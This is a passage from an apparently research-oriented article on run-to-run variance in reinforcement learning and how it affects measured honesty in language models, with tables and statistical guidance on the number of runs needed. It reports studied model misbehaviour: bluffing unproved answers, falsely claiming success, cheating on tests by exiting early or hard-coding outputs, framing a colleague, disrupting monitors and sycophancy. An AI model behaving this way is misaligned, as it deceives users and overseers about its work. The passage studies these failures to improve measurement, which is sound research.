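The main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 865 correct solutions and 135 examples of honestly reporting failure. They then ran 300 steps of a GRPO variant 20 times, with a different seed each time. The reward depended on whether the model solved the problem, not on whether it admitted failure.

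After training, the runs solved between 34% and 49% of the test problems, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. The share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 18.5 points. Each run produced 480 answers, more than half of them wrong, so sampling noise alone would give the admission rate a standard deviation of about 3 points. Removing the sampling variance leaves a standard deviation of about 18.3 points.

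The test used only 20 problems, selected because the starting model had failed them and admitted it. Feng and colleagues therefore checked the runs on 100 problems, including 80 not selected this way. Disclosure varied between runs at least as much on those 80 problems as in the original test. Solve rates on the full 100 varied no more than chance would produce, so the larger test found no real difference in skill between the runs, even though they differed greatly in honesty about failure.

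Some of the spread came from differences in wording. The main score comes from a program that searches for phrases such as "unable to find", and it misses admissions phrased in other ways. When Feng and colleagues counted an admission under any of their broader definitions, the standard deviation fell from 18.5 points to 11.3, which is still several times the sampling noise. False claims of success, which are closer to lying than silence is, made up between 9% and 28% of failures.

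The starting model admitted 68% of its failures, and ten runs ended above that level and ten below. The average fell to 63%, but its standard error was about 4 points, so the fall could be due to chance. A researcher with a single run could have reported anything from a 42-point fall to a 23-point rise. The spread grew during training, from 6 points at step 15 to 14 at step 150 and 18.5 at the end. A run's rank at step 150 was a poor predictor of its rank at step 300.

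Even runs with the same seed could differ widely. Feng and colleagues trained six versions with one seed, changing only how the computer divided each batch of answers for processing. The division affects only rounding, yet disclosure ranged from 19% to 85%. When they repeated a run with the same division on the same type of hardware, the result was identical every time.

In another experiment, they restored the complete state of a run at step 150 and changed only the randomness of the answers sampled afterwards. The final disclosure rate across ten continuations ranged from 11% to 88%. This was the widest range in eight such tests, some of which tested a neutral phrase. The typical standard deviation was 10 percentage points.

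### Why disclosure varied more than skill

To test whether admissions of failure are unusually fragile, Feng and colleagues trained models to say "Thanks for the question." In one version, the phrase appeared at random in half of the fine-tuning examples. After reinforcement learning, the share of answers containing it ranged from 0% to 90% across 20 runs. In another version, a marker in the prompt determined when the phrase should appear, and the models from 19 of 20 runs followed this rule perfectly. The reward did not depend on the phrase in either version. The instability therefore seems to depend on how precisely training specifies when a behaviour should occur, not on anything special about honesty.

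This fits the expectation that dispositions vary more between runs than the rewarded skill does. Solving more problems earns more reward, so training pushes every run towards doing that. If two ways of ending a failed answer earn the same reward, there is no similar pressure for runs to settle on the same one.

The spread was larger for OLMo-2-1B on Countdown and for Qwen2.5-1.5B on a path-finding task. It was also large for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, although that model's solve rate varied more too. Eight runs with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, ended within 14 points of each other, and three runs of a distilled Qwen model stayed within 8 points.

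Phrase-matching scores also varied widely, from 6% to 63%, across eight runs of a 32-billion-parameter model. Feng and colleagues asked this model to report failures instead of fine-tuning it to do so, because fine-tuning on 135 failure reports might have taught an unusually shallow habit.

Changing the training method can reduce the variation between runs. When Feng and colleagues penalised the model for moving away from its starting behaviour on failed answers, the standard deviation of disclosure fell from 18.9 points to 8.9 in the small Qwen model and from 28.1 to 9.0 in the 7-billion-parameter model. The small model solved fewer problems as a result, while the larger model solved slightly more.

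These results all come from puzzles with checkable answers, and mostly from small models. They show how far an unrewarded form of honesty can vary between runs, but not how often this happens when commercial models are trained.

### Runs that are not repeats, and repeats that are pooled

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users inappropriately, after 40 GRPO runs. Each run emphasised or suppressed a different value, so none repeats another, and the differences between their scores do not measure run-to-run variance. Individual runs show little, since 38 of the 40 confidence intervals overlap the one for a neutral baseline.

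The runs are much more informative together than individually. Nineteen of the 20 runs that emphasised a value scored above the baseline, and all 20 that suppressed one scored below it. This pattern would almost never occur if each run were equally likely to score above or below the baseline. Runs of related recipes can therefore establish the general direction of an effect, but they can't show how much two runs with the same value would differ.

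*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) pooled results from two training seeds into a single interval for each deception rate. One model's rate was 21% before training, 17–18% after training aimed at honesty, and 23–25% after supervised or preference training aimed at business goals. If runs differed by even a few percentage points, a pooled interval based on individual answers could make changes of this size look more certain than they are.

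Runs that differ only in their seed sometimes behave very differently. Of ten such runs in *hacktrace* (2026), seven learned to cheat on the visible tests, two collapsed and solved nothing, and one stayed honest but passed almost no tests.

### The observed spreads

Feng and colleagues give a score for each run and an estimate of its evaluation noise. The published figures for the Olmo pairs and *Why2Speak* allow a rough calculation. Jose and Stastny report each run separately, which allows a fair comparison of recipes, but their range of scores still includes evaluation noise. None of the rows below measures refusal of harmful requests.

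| Source and recipe | Trait | Runs | Spread between runs | More than evaluation noise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues, Olmo-7B, documents | Framing a colleague | 2 | 39% and 65% | Yes, in this one scenario |
| Golechha and colleagues, Olmo-7B, combined | Framing a colleague | 2 | 44% and 71% | Yes, in this one scenario |
| Golechha and colleagues, Olmo-32B, documents | Framing a colleague | 2 | 15% and 25% | Not shown |
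| Jose and Stastny, exploits described in the prompt | Average misalignment, 0 to 1 | 5 | 0.25 to 0.36 | Not separated |
| Jose and Stastny, after synthetic documents | Average misalignment, 0 to 1 | 4 | 0.37 to 0.55 | Not separated |
| Mendi and Bent, accuracy reward | Dependence on reasoning | 3 | −7.0 to +11.0 points | Yes |
| Mendi and Bent, added bonus | Dependence on reasoning | 3 | +6.3 to +11.0 points | Not shown |
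| Feng and colleagues, Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | Admitting failure | 20 | 26% to 90%, SD 18.5 points | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues, OLMo 1B, Countdown | Admitting failure | 20 | 7% to 90%, SD 25.5 points | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues, Qwen 1.5B, path-finding | Admitting failure | 20 | 0% to 99%, SD 34.9 points | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues, Qwen 7B, Countdown | Admitting failure | 19 | 0% to 77%, SD 28.1 points | Yes |
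| Feng and colleagues, Qwen 32B, Countdown | Admitting failure when asked to | 8 | 6% to 63%, SD 23.8 points | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues, Qwen 1.5B, PPO | Admitting failure | 8 | 67% to 81%, SD 4.7 points | Probably |
| *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception* | Deceiving users | 2 | Seeds pooled | Not separated |

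## When identical runs end in opposite places

An average and a standard deviation describe repeated runs well when most of them end near the middle. With some recipes the runs split instead, as the *hacktrace* runs did.

Suppose a recipe produces ten models, of which eight are 90% honest and two are 5% honest. The mean is 73% and the standard deviation is 36 points. No model scored near 73%, and one standard deviation above the mean would be 109%, which is impossible. A developer would learn more from being told that one run in five collapsed and the rest reached 90%.

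Runs of the same recipe can end far apart in real experiments. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) used supervised learning to train small models to imitate a larger one. One recipe's scores had a standard deviation of 48.7 points over three runs, one of which collapsed to 0.9%. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) used GRPO to train agents on multi-step tasks. With one recipe for an 8-billion-parameter model, two of three runs collapsed permanently, and the third gave the best result of any run that used the same training signal. Both studies measured ability. The most detailed evidence on honesty comes from Bottman and Oblomkov.

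### A safe bluff and a risky honest answer

In most of their runs, they replaced the program-checking task with a logic task of the same structure, for which they could generate as many problems as they needed.

Each problem lists some facts, some rules and a goal. Suppose the facts are A and B, the goal is D, and the rules are that A and B together give C, that C gives D, and that F gives E. The goal follows from the facts. If the second rule is changed so that F gives D, the goal no longer follows, because nothing gives F. The real problems have 20 such statements.

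The model answers either "derivable", with a proof, or "underivable", with a complete list of everything that does follow. A program checks the proof or the list, which serves as the answer's certificate. The reward is then:

- 1 for "derivable" with a valid proof
- b for "derivable" without one
- r for "underivable" with a valid list
- 0 for "underivable" with a faulty list

When the goal doesn't follow, no valid proof exists, so "derivable" is a bluff that always earns b. The honest answer earns r only if the model gets the whole list right. A stricter reward could give nothing for unproved claims, but Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded them on purpose, to imitate the uncheckable verdict "correct" in the programming task.

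They measured honesty as the share of 400 new underivable problems that the model called underivable. A run *survived* if this share was at least 60% at its last evaluation and *collapsed* if it was at most 20%. Runs in between were undecided. Before reinforcement learning, their main model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, was 99% honest, and its success rate p, the share of its lists that were valid, was 77%.

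### Which answer a training step favours

An honest attempt earns pr on average, and a bluff earns b. GRPO compares the answers within a group, so if k of the n answers to an underivable problem are bluffs, the expected advantages are

bluff: (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

honest attempt: k/n × (pr − b)

In one setting, b was 0.6 and r was 0.621, so pr was 0.48 and the payoff ratio pr/b was 0.80. In a group with two bluffs and six honest attempts, each bluff has an expected advantage of +0.09 and each honest attempt has one of −0.03. Training therefore makes bluffs more common, as it does for any mixed group when b is larger than pr. If the success rate never changed, honesty should survive when pr/b is above 1 and collapse when it is below 1.

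These formulas apply to the version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that dividing would lower the threshold for this model from about 1 to about 0.77, though they didn't train any models that way. Two teams with identical rewards could thus get opposite results if only one team's software does this division.

### A race between bluffing and skill

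The success rate does change, because the checker rewards only valid lists and the model gets better at writing them. If the rate rises above b/r while honest attempts are still common, training starts to favour honesty and the run recovers. If honest attempts disappear first, the model can no longer get better at them, and the collapse looks permanent.

These are the runs from the main model at and around the threshold, with the percentage of honest verdicts at each step:

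| pr/b | Run | Step 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Seed 1 | 85 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 0.80 | Seed 1, other hardware | 89 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 0.80 | Seed 2 | 81 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 0.93 | Seed 1 | 89 | 40 | 44 | 59 | 76 | – |
| 0.93 | Seed 2 | 91 | 67 | 35 | 7 | 35 | – |
| 0.95 | Seed 1 | 88 | 47 | 30 | 43 | 82 | 85 |
| 0.95 | Seed 2 | 89 | 61 | 42 | 6 | 38 | 68 |
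| 0.95 | Seed 3 | 90 | 54 | 48 | 71 | 62 | 78 |
| 0.95 | Seed 4 | 88 | 58 | 39 | 72 | 69 | 83 |
| 1.07 | Seed 1 | 89 | 84 | 90 | 96 | 94 | – |
| 1.07 | Seed 2 | 93 | 94 | 96 | 97 | 96 | – |

At 0.80, the model would have needed valid lists about 97% of the time before honesty earned more reward than bluffing, and no run survived. At 0.95, it needed about 81%. All four runs passed that level, reaching 86% to 87% by step 160, and survived. Nearly all of this was real improvement rather than a shift toward easier problems, because the starting model had done only about one point better on the problems the runs still attempted honestly than on problems in general.

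One of the two runs at 0.93 survived. Both were equally honest and equally good at writing lists through step 30. Honesty then fell faster in the run that eventually survived, reaching 40% by step 40, when the other run was still at 67%. A developer who kept the more honest model at step 40 would have kept the run that did not survive.

The second run at 0.93 is less certain to have ended in a different place. It rose from 7% at step 80 to 35% at step 100, when training stopped. The second run at 0.95 took almost the same path, from 6% to 38%, and then reached 68% after 60 more steps. If all the runs at 0.95 had also stopped at step 100, three of the four would have counted as survivors.

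Bottman and Oblomkov also built a simulation of the race. They set its constants using only runs further from the threshold, and the only randomness came from which answers the model sampled. Over the lengths of the actual runs, the simulation gave a survival chance of 0 at a ratio of 0.80, between 0.15 and 0.59 at 0.93, and 1 at 0.95. The range at 0.93 comes from two versions of the simulation that fit the earlier runs equally well. One survivor in two runs is too little evidence to choose between them, since the probability of that result is about 26% if the survival chance is 0.15 and 48% if it is 0.59.

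In a stricter test on problems with longer proofs, the researchers recorded their prediction before running the experiment. At a ratio of 0.92, the simulation predicted that each run had a 4% to 13% chance of surviving, and none of the three runs survived. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a recipe with a true survival chance of 30% would also produce no survivors in three runs about a third of the time.

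### Early falls that reverse

Above the threshold, every run of the main model ended honest, but the four runs at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25 first fell from 99% honest to between 84% and 94%, then recovered to between 94% and 98%.

The fall came from the other half of the training problems, where "derivable" is the right answer. The model quickly learned to stop saying "underivable" on those, and the habit carried over to problems where "underivable" was true. Bottman and Oblomkov show that, to a first approximation, a training step raises honesty only if

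pr/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (Wₒ × c)/(Wₜ × b)

Wₜ measures how undecided the model still is between the two verdicts on underivable problems, and Wₒ measures the same on derivable ones. The term c is how much more the right verdict pays on derivable problems, and s is how strongly an update on one kind of problem affects the other. (Strictly, p here gives more weight to the problems on which the model is still undecided.)

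Before training, s was 1.03, Wₒ was 1.57 times Wₜ, and c was about 1. With b at 0.6, κ was about 2.7, so honesty would have risen from the first step only at a ratio above 3.7. But as the model settled on the right answer to derivable problems, Wₒ and κ both fell towards zero. Five runs above the threshold first met the condition between steps 11 and 18. Honesty on the training problems began to rise only between steps 29 and 34, partly because the optimizer carries earlier updates forward.

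With 400 test problems, a fall from 99% to 84% is far too large to be evaluation noise. A paired test of the first checkpoint and the one at step 40 would correctly show that the model had become less honest. But the same run was back at 96% by step 80, so the fall is not evidence that honesty decays under this recipe.

The programming task had much deeper dips. At a ratio of 1.25, one model went from catching 66% of buggy programs to catching none at step 40, then recovered to 39% by step 100. At 0.95, the same model also caught none at step 40 but never recovered, so the scores at that step could not show which run would recover.

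Bottman and Oblomkov tested their explanation by removing correct programs from the training data, which sets κ to zero. The dip disappeared, and the model caught 92% of buggy programs at step 10, compared with 26% when the data included correct programs. But by step 30 it was calling every correct program buggy. This is a single run, but the effect is very large and in the predicted direction.

### Paying at random

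Bottman and Oblomkov used their lottery reward to check that runs below the threshold recover because skill improves. For the main model, an honest verdict had a 77% chance of earning r, equal to the starting success rate, however good the list was.

The comparison covered nine pairs of runs below the threshold, six with the main model and three on the longer proofs, where the lottery gave rewards at that model's starting rate of 66%. With the checker, five runs survived, two were undecided and two collapsed. With the lottery, all nine collapsed, so the seed mattered only when the model had a chance to improve in time. If the type of reward made no difference, all five survivors would be checker runs about 1.5% of the time. Above the threshold, at a ratio of 1.07, a lottery run ended 87% honest, so random rewards don't destroy honesty by themselves.

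The collapsed models' internal activations still showed which goals followed from the facts. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the main model's activations to separate derivable from underivable problems. In the ten collapsed runs, the same classifier ranked a random derivable problem above a random underivable one 92% to 99% of the time. This supports calling the behaviour bluffing rather than a loss of skill.

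The race also suggests that the outcome would depend less on luck if training started with a large reward for honest answers and reduced it once the model's skill had improved. On the longer proofs, three runs trained this way ended 78% to 82% honest, while three runs that skipped the first stage ended 20% to 47% honest at the same final reward. But the reward can be too large. At a ratio of 3, two programming models ended up calling about half of all correct programs buggy.

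The models had 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and trained for at most 200 steps, on one artificial logic task, one programming task and school mathematics. Each programming setting was run with only one seed, as were most of the settings used to locate the threshold. Rewards in ordinary use would rarely have a payoff ratio that could be calculated so exactly, so it is hard to say how often commercial training runs come close to such a threshold.

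When a training recipe strongly favors one outcome, runs with different seeds can give similar results. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO with a flawed checker raised the share of answers that exploited the flaw from 56% to 98% on average, and the share rose in all five seeds. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) studied training on answers written by outdated copies of the model. At each learning rate that led to collapse, all three seeds collapsed in the same batch.

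### Gradual odds that look like a jump

The chance that a run survives may change gradually between settings where every run survives and settings where none does. With only a few runs at each setting, this change can look like a sudden jump.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran enough seeds to see the whole distribution of results, though they used supervised training and measured skills rather than honesty. In one experiment, they trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, one group of models solved most of the problems and another solved almost none. As the models grew, the most common result jumped abruptly from failure to success, but the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

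They found the same pattern in a language model with half a billion parameters. They replaced its last layers with random weights and retrained it on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most models scored near zero because they never learned the answer format. At 10%, the runs split into two groups, one near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, every run learned the format.

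Suppose the true chance that a run stays honest is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five evenly spaced payoffs. A researcher who trains three runs at each payoff and reports the majority result would report that honesty survives with a probability of 3%, 22%, 50%, 78% and 97%. The reported change would be steeper than the real one. With one run at each payoff, every result is either yes or no, so any change between payoffs appears as a jump.

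This applies to Bottman and Oblomkov's results too. Zero survivors from two seeds at a ratio of 0.80 is consistent with a true survival chance as high as 78%, and four out of four at 0.95 is consistent with one as low as 47%, so the counts alone don't establish a sharp threshold. The better evidence is how completely the runs at 0.80 collapsed and the explanation of why they couldn't recover.

A split may not show up in ordinary training curves. In the multiple-choice experiment, Zhao and colleagues found that the overall training loss formed a single smooth cluster across seeds, even though the loss on the questions did not. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) reports something similar for models that learn to predict the results of an agent's actions. Five of eight runs with identical code collapsed, while their loss on held-out data kept improving.

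### Different goals from the same training

Two runs can also earn the same reward while learning to pursue different things. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 small agents, which were not language models, to find an object in a maze. In their first experiment, 100 agents that differed only in seed learned to reach a yellow line. The researchers then offered each agent a choice between a yellow gem, which had the right colour, and a line of another colour, which had the right shape.

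Most agents went for the gem when the line was red. When it was green, many of the same agents went for the line, while others still went for the gem. Both groups navigated the maze competently.

The agents' choices depend largely on which colour channel they rely on, and have little to do with colour or shape as people understand them. The agents receive an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line by watching either one. An agent that happened to rely on green will later head for a green line, and one that relied on red will prefer the yellow gem. Training rewarded both equally, so chance determined which channel an agent used. In a simpler version of the maze, an agent's preference between a red and a green line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the red line and the gem, so other differences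 between the agents must matter too.

Many agents had no strong preference, so the agents did not always fall into two neat groups. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek searched 11 tests for oddities, so it isn't surprising that they found some. But they tested each agent on 1,000 mazes per test, which rules out evaluation noise as the cause of such a strong preference.

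The resemblance to honesty is only an analogy, but a relevant one. If a reward doesn't distinguish honest from dishonest ways of working, equal rewards and skill across runs are weak evidence of which way a particular run has learned.

### How easily a few runs miss a collapse

If each run has probability q of collapsing, the chance that n independent runs all avoid it is (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 20%, an experiment with three runs will show no collapse about 51% of the time (0.8³).

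| True share of runs that collapse | Chance that 3 runs show none | Chance that 5 runs show none | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 5 |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 14 |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 97% | 95% | 299 |

For an outcome as rare as the one agent in 512, a researcher would need about 1,530 runs.

The same calculation, run in reverse, shows how common collapse could be when no run shows it, as it does for harmful acts in a set of transcripts. If five runs show no collapse, the true share of runs that collapse could still be as high as 45%, because at that rate the chance of seeing none in five is about 5% (0.55⁵). After ten runs without a collapse the limit is 26%, and after twenty it is 14%. Testing each model on more questions doesn't lower these limits.

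Seeing a collapse doesn't show how often collapses happen either. If one of five runs collapses, the 95% interval for the true collapse rate is 0.5% to 72%. For *hacktrace*, where seven of ten runs cheated, the interval is 35% to 93%. These intervals apply to how often an outcome occurs. Detecting a change in an average score takes a different calculation.

How much this matters depends on the developer's plans. A developer who will train one model and test it thoroughly before release can discard a collapsed run, losing the computing time spent on it. But recommending the recipe to others, or claiming that it preserves honesty, requires knowing how often it fails.

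### Showing the runs as they are

The simplest safeguard is to plot every run as its own line. Bottman and Oblomkov list every logic run's score at each evaluation, so readers can see that the "undecided" run at 0.93 was climbing when it stopped, which an average with an error band would have hidden.

If the runs form groups, a report should give the fraction that collapsed, with an uncertainty interval, and the average score within each group. Researchers should define a collapse before training, because if they pick the cutoff afterwards, they can usually move an awkward run from one group to the other. They should also count undecided runs separately and state the length of training. With only a handful of runs, it may be impossible to tell two groups from one widely spread group. Zhao and colleagues could confirm their two groups with a statistical test, but they had 80 runs per setting.

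Averages are also misleading when runs change in the same way but at different times. Suppose four runs each drop suddenly from 95% honest to 10%, at steps 100, 200, 300 and 400. Their average falls to 74%, then 53%, 31% and 10%, which looks like a gradual decline that none of the runs went through.

Such differences in timing are common. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on programming problems with exploitable graders and defined the *onset* of cheating as the first step at which at least half of the answers cheat. For each of eight recipes, they ran ten seeds, split them into two groups of five, and compared the groups' median onsets. The two medians differed by 24% on average. That average includes one recipe with no difference, probably because none of its runs reached the onset before training ended. For the other seven, the differences ranged from 9% to 45%.

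When onset varies this much, it helps to align the curves so that step 0 is each run's onset, because the plot then shows what usually happens to honesty before and after cheating takes hold. Golechha and colleagues did something similar by hand when they picked their checkpoints. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a fixed rule instead. It smooths the gap between the flawed reward and a clean one, smooths the frequency of the shortcut, and finds the first step at which both are past their thresholds. It repeats this for 12 pairs of thresholds chosen in advance and takes the most common step.

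Aligning curves at the onset can create a false pattern. If a noisy score fluctuates around 50% and the researcher aligns every run at the first point where it falls below that level, the average will show a sudden drop at step 0 even if the underlying rate never changed. Smoothing reduces the problem, and using one set of answers to find the onset and another to draw the curve largely avoids it. Runs that never reach the onset can't be aligned and are left out of the plot, so the researcher has to report how many there were.

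## How many runs a claim about a training recipe needs

A developer who uses a training recipe will run it with a new seed. A claim that the recipe makes models less honest is therefore about runs that nobody has done yet, and the evidence for it has to come from a sample of runs. This makes the run the unit of replication. All the answers from one trained model share that model's history, including its data order and whatever it happened to sample early in training. Collecting more answers from that model measures its honesty more precisely, but gives little evidence about whether the recipe would have the same effect in other runs.

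### What more questions cannot fix

Suppose a researcher trains R models with one recipe, measures how much each model's honesty changed on n questions, and averages the R changes. If the evaluation noise is independent from run to run, the variance of that average is

σ²/R + E/(nR)

Here σ² is the run-to-run variance of the true change, and E is the variance of the measured change on a single question. Adding questions pushes the second term towards zero but does not change σ²/R, which only more runs can lower.

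The table gives the standard error of the average change, in percentage points, when σ is 5 points and E is 0.2. A model has this value of E if its verdicts differ on 20% of questions when it is tested twice.

| Questions per run | 1 run | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| unlimited | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

Five runs with 100 questions each measure the recipe's average effect better than one run with 10,000. The single-run column also assumes a known σ, which a researcher can't estimate from one run.

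The formula is slightly optimistic when every run answers the same questions, as is usual. If the test happens to include many topics on which this recipe does unusual damage, the resulting error will appear in every run, and averaging over runs won't remove it. Only adding questions reduces this error, so a study with twenty runs and thirty questions may need more questions before it needs more runs.

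### Five runs, two answers

Suppose five runs of a recipe change a model's honesty by −6, −4, −5, −1 and +1 points. The average is −3. The standard deviation of the five changes is 2.9 points, and dividing it by √5 gives a standard error of 1.3. The *t-statistic*, the average divided by its standard error, is −2.3. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the t-test uses a wider distribution than the normal one. The p-value is 0.08, and the 95% interval runs from −6.6 to +0.6. This is some evidence that the recipe lowers honesty, but an average effect of zero is still plausible.

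Suppose each run answered 1,000 questions and the researcher pools all 5,000 as if they were independent. With E at 0.2, the standard error falls to 0.63 points, the interval runs from −4.2 to −1.8, and the p-value is about two in a million.

Both calculations use the same data. The pooled one tests whether these five models became less honest on average, which they almost certainly did, but it can't show that a sixth run would also produce a less honest model.

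More questions would barely help. The variance of the five changes is 8.5 squared points. About 2 of that is evaluation noise from using 1,000 questions, and the remaining 6.5 or so comes from real differences between runs. With unlimited questions, the standard error would fall only from 1.3 to 1.1, and if the average change stayed at −3 points, the p-value would still be about 0.06. Five more runs with the same average and spread would lower the p-value to 0.01. The researcher should fix the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the result becomes significant produces too many false positives.

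### The lowest p-value a few runs can give

The t-test assumes that results from different runs roughly follow a bell curve. Five results are too few to check this assumption, and the assumption is badly wrong for recipes whose runs split into honest and collapsed groups. An *exact permutation test* does not make it.

With three runs for each of two recipes, a two-sided permutation test cannot give a p-value below 0.10. The test assumes that the choice of recipe makes no difference, so every way of dividing the six scores into two groups of three is equally likely. There are 20 ways, and the p-value is the share of them that give a difference between the group averages at least as large as the observed one. The most extreme result is that all three runs of one recipe score below all three of the other. Even then, swapping the two labels gives an equally large difference in the opposite direction,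 so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

Eight runs can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so with four runs per recipe the smallest possible p-value falls to 2/70, or 0.029. With five runs per recipe, it is 0.008. A team that plans only three runs per recipe can't get a significant result from this test at the 0.05 threshold, whatever the scores. Mendi and Bent compared two rewards with three runs each, and the six scores give a p-value of 0.50. If a team makes two comparisons and applies a Bonferroni correction, the threshold drops to 0.025, and four runs per recipe are also too few.

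A similar test works for comparing a single recipe with its starting model. If training has no systematic effect, and rises and falls of the same size are equally likely, each change could as easily have had the opposite sign. Five runs give 32 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.06, and getting below 0.05 takes at least six runs. For the changes of −6, −4, −5, −1 and +1, six of the 32 patterns put the average at least 3 points from zero, so the p-value is 0.19. The t-test gives a lower p-value of 0.08, but it assumes that the changes come from a bell curve.

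### An experiment that counted runs

Jose and Stastny reported an experiment in September 2026 that shows the practical effect of the choice of unit. They tested whether a developer can protect a model in advance against harm from later training. Inoculation prompting requires control over the prompts during reinforcement learning, so they tried to put the same idea into the model beforehand, so that it would survive training the developer doesn't control.

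They generated about 56,000 synthetic documents that present exploiting a grader as a useful way for developers to find and patch weaknesses, then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on an equal mix of these documents and ordinary text. The model's answers suggested that it had absorbed this view. It described such exploits favourably, held to the view in debates and under hostile prompts, and approved more of its own exploits than the original model did.

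The models then went through reinforcement learning with GRPO on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. A model could pass by exiting before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected outputs, and the prompt hinted at both. Conditions that started from the original model had five runs each, and those that started from the document-trained model had four. Some conditions added an inoculation prompt, and others used a patched version of the problems with nothing to exploit.

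The misalignment score averages ten measures. Eight are ratings from Petri, an automated auditor that acts out scenarios with the model, and two are Frame Colleague and Monitor Disruption. Training on the documents raised the misalignment score instead of lowering it as intended. Among runs that learned to cheat without an inoculation prompt, those from the document-trained model scored 0.37 to 0.55, and those from the original model scored 0.25 to 0.36. The document-trained runs had higher averages on all ten measures.

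The error bars in the main chart come from resampling evaluation results pooled across runs. Jose and Stastny point out that this treats the evaluation sample as the unit and can understate run-to-run variance, so they reduced each run to a single score, recalculated the intervals by resampling whole runs, and plotted every run as a dot. They also ran an exact permutation test. Nine runs can be split into groups of four and five in 126 ways. Because the groups are unequal, putting the highest scores in the other group doesn't have to give an equally large difference, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008. The comparison between these groups reached that minimum, as did the comparison between document-trained runs and runs from the original model with an inoculation prompt.

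The lowest possible p-value reflects the order of the runs, not the size of the gap between the groups, so it would have been the same if the document-trained runs had all scored 0.9. The highest score in one group and the lowest in the other were only about 0.01 apart, but if those two runs had traded places, the p-value would have risen only to about 0.016.

Part of the gap may predate reinforcement learning, because the document-trained model was already somewhat misaligned on Monitor Disruption before it began. Without that test, the two p-values are 0.016 and 0.024 (two and three of the 126 arrangements). The gap might also reflect more practice at cheating, since the document-trained runs learned to cheat earlier. Jose and Stastny answer that once every answer in a group cheats successfully, all the advantages are near zero and the model stops learning. Misalignment in these runs did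 stay flat from that point on.

A more serious limitation is that the four runs appear to share one document-trained model, so they repeat the reinforcement learning but not the document training. The test therefore supports a claim only about this document-trained model. A second round of document training might have produced a model that reacts differently, just as models from different pretraining runs had different weaknesses to jailbreaks.

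Jose and Stastny suggest that such documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. In a separate experiment, documents that linked cheating to consequentialist ethics made models more consequentialist after they learned to cheat. The contrast is suggestive, but it comes from one model and one training environment.

### Choosing the number of runs

The calculation for questions also works for runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ between two recipes at the 5% level, each recipe needs about

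R = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ²/δ²

runs, where σ is now the standard deviation of the measured scores across runs, including evaluation noise. With σ at 5 points, a 5-point difference takes 16 runs per recipe, a 3-point difference takes 44, and a 2-point difference takes about 99. Measuring a change from a fixed starting model takes half as many runs of the one recipe, because only one side of the comparison varies.

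These figures treat σ as known. If the researcher estimates it from the same runs, the comparison needs about one more run per recipe, which raises the figures to 17, 45 and 100. The correction matters most for large effects. For a 10-point difference, the formula gives four runs per recipe, but a t-test would detect the difference only about 65% of the time with four runs each, compared with 79% with five.

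| Runs per recipe | Lowest p-value in a permutation test | Difference that a t-test detects 80% of the time (σ = 5 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 15 points |
| 4 | 0.029 | 12 points |
| 5 | 0.008 | 10 points |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 6.6 points |
| 20 | below 0.00001 | 4.5 points |

A standard deviation of 5 points may be too low an estimate for honesty. Feng and colleagues found 18.5 points for admitting failure, so detecting a 10-point difference between two recipes would take about 54 runs of each. With a penalty for moving away from the starting behaviour, the standard deviation was 8.9 points, and about 13 runs of each would be enough. Making a recipe more consistent can therefore save more computing time than refining the statistics.

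Planning also requires an estimate of σ, and a small pilot study gives an imprecise one. If five pilot runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% interval for the true value is about 3 to 14. Detecting a 5-point difference could then take from 6 to about 130 runs per recipe. It is sensible to use a value towards the upper end of the interval, or to pool estimates from several similar recipes.

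All of this assumes that the researcher reports every run. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes the field's published record as the small fraction of runs that worked. If a team restarts crashed or odd-looking runs and reports only the rest, the reported spread will be smaller than the spread a new user of the recipe would see, and the number of runs calculated from it will be too low.

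### Runs and questions in one model

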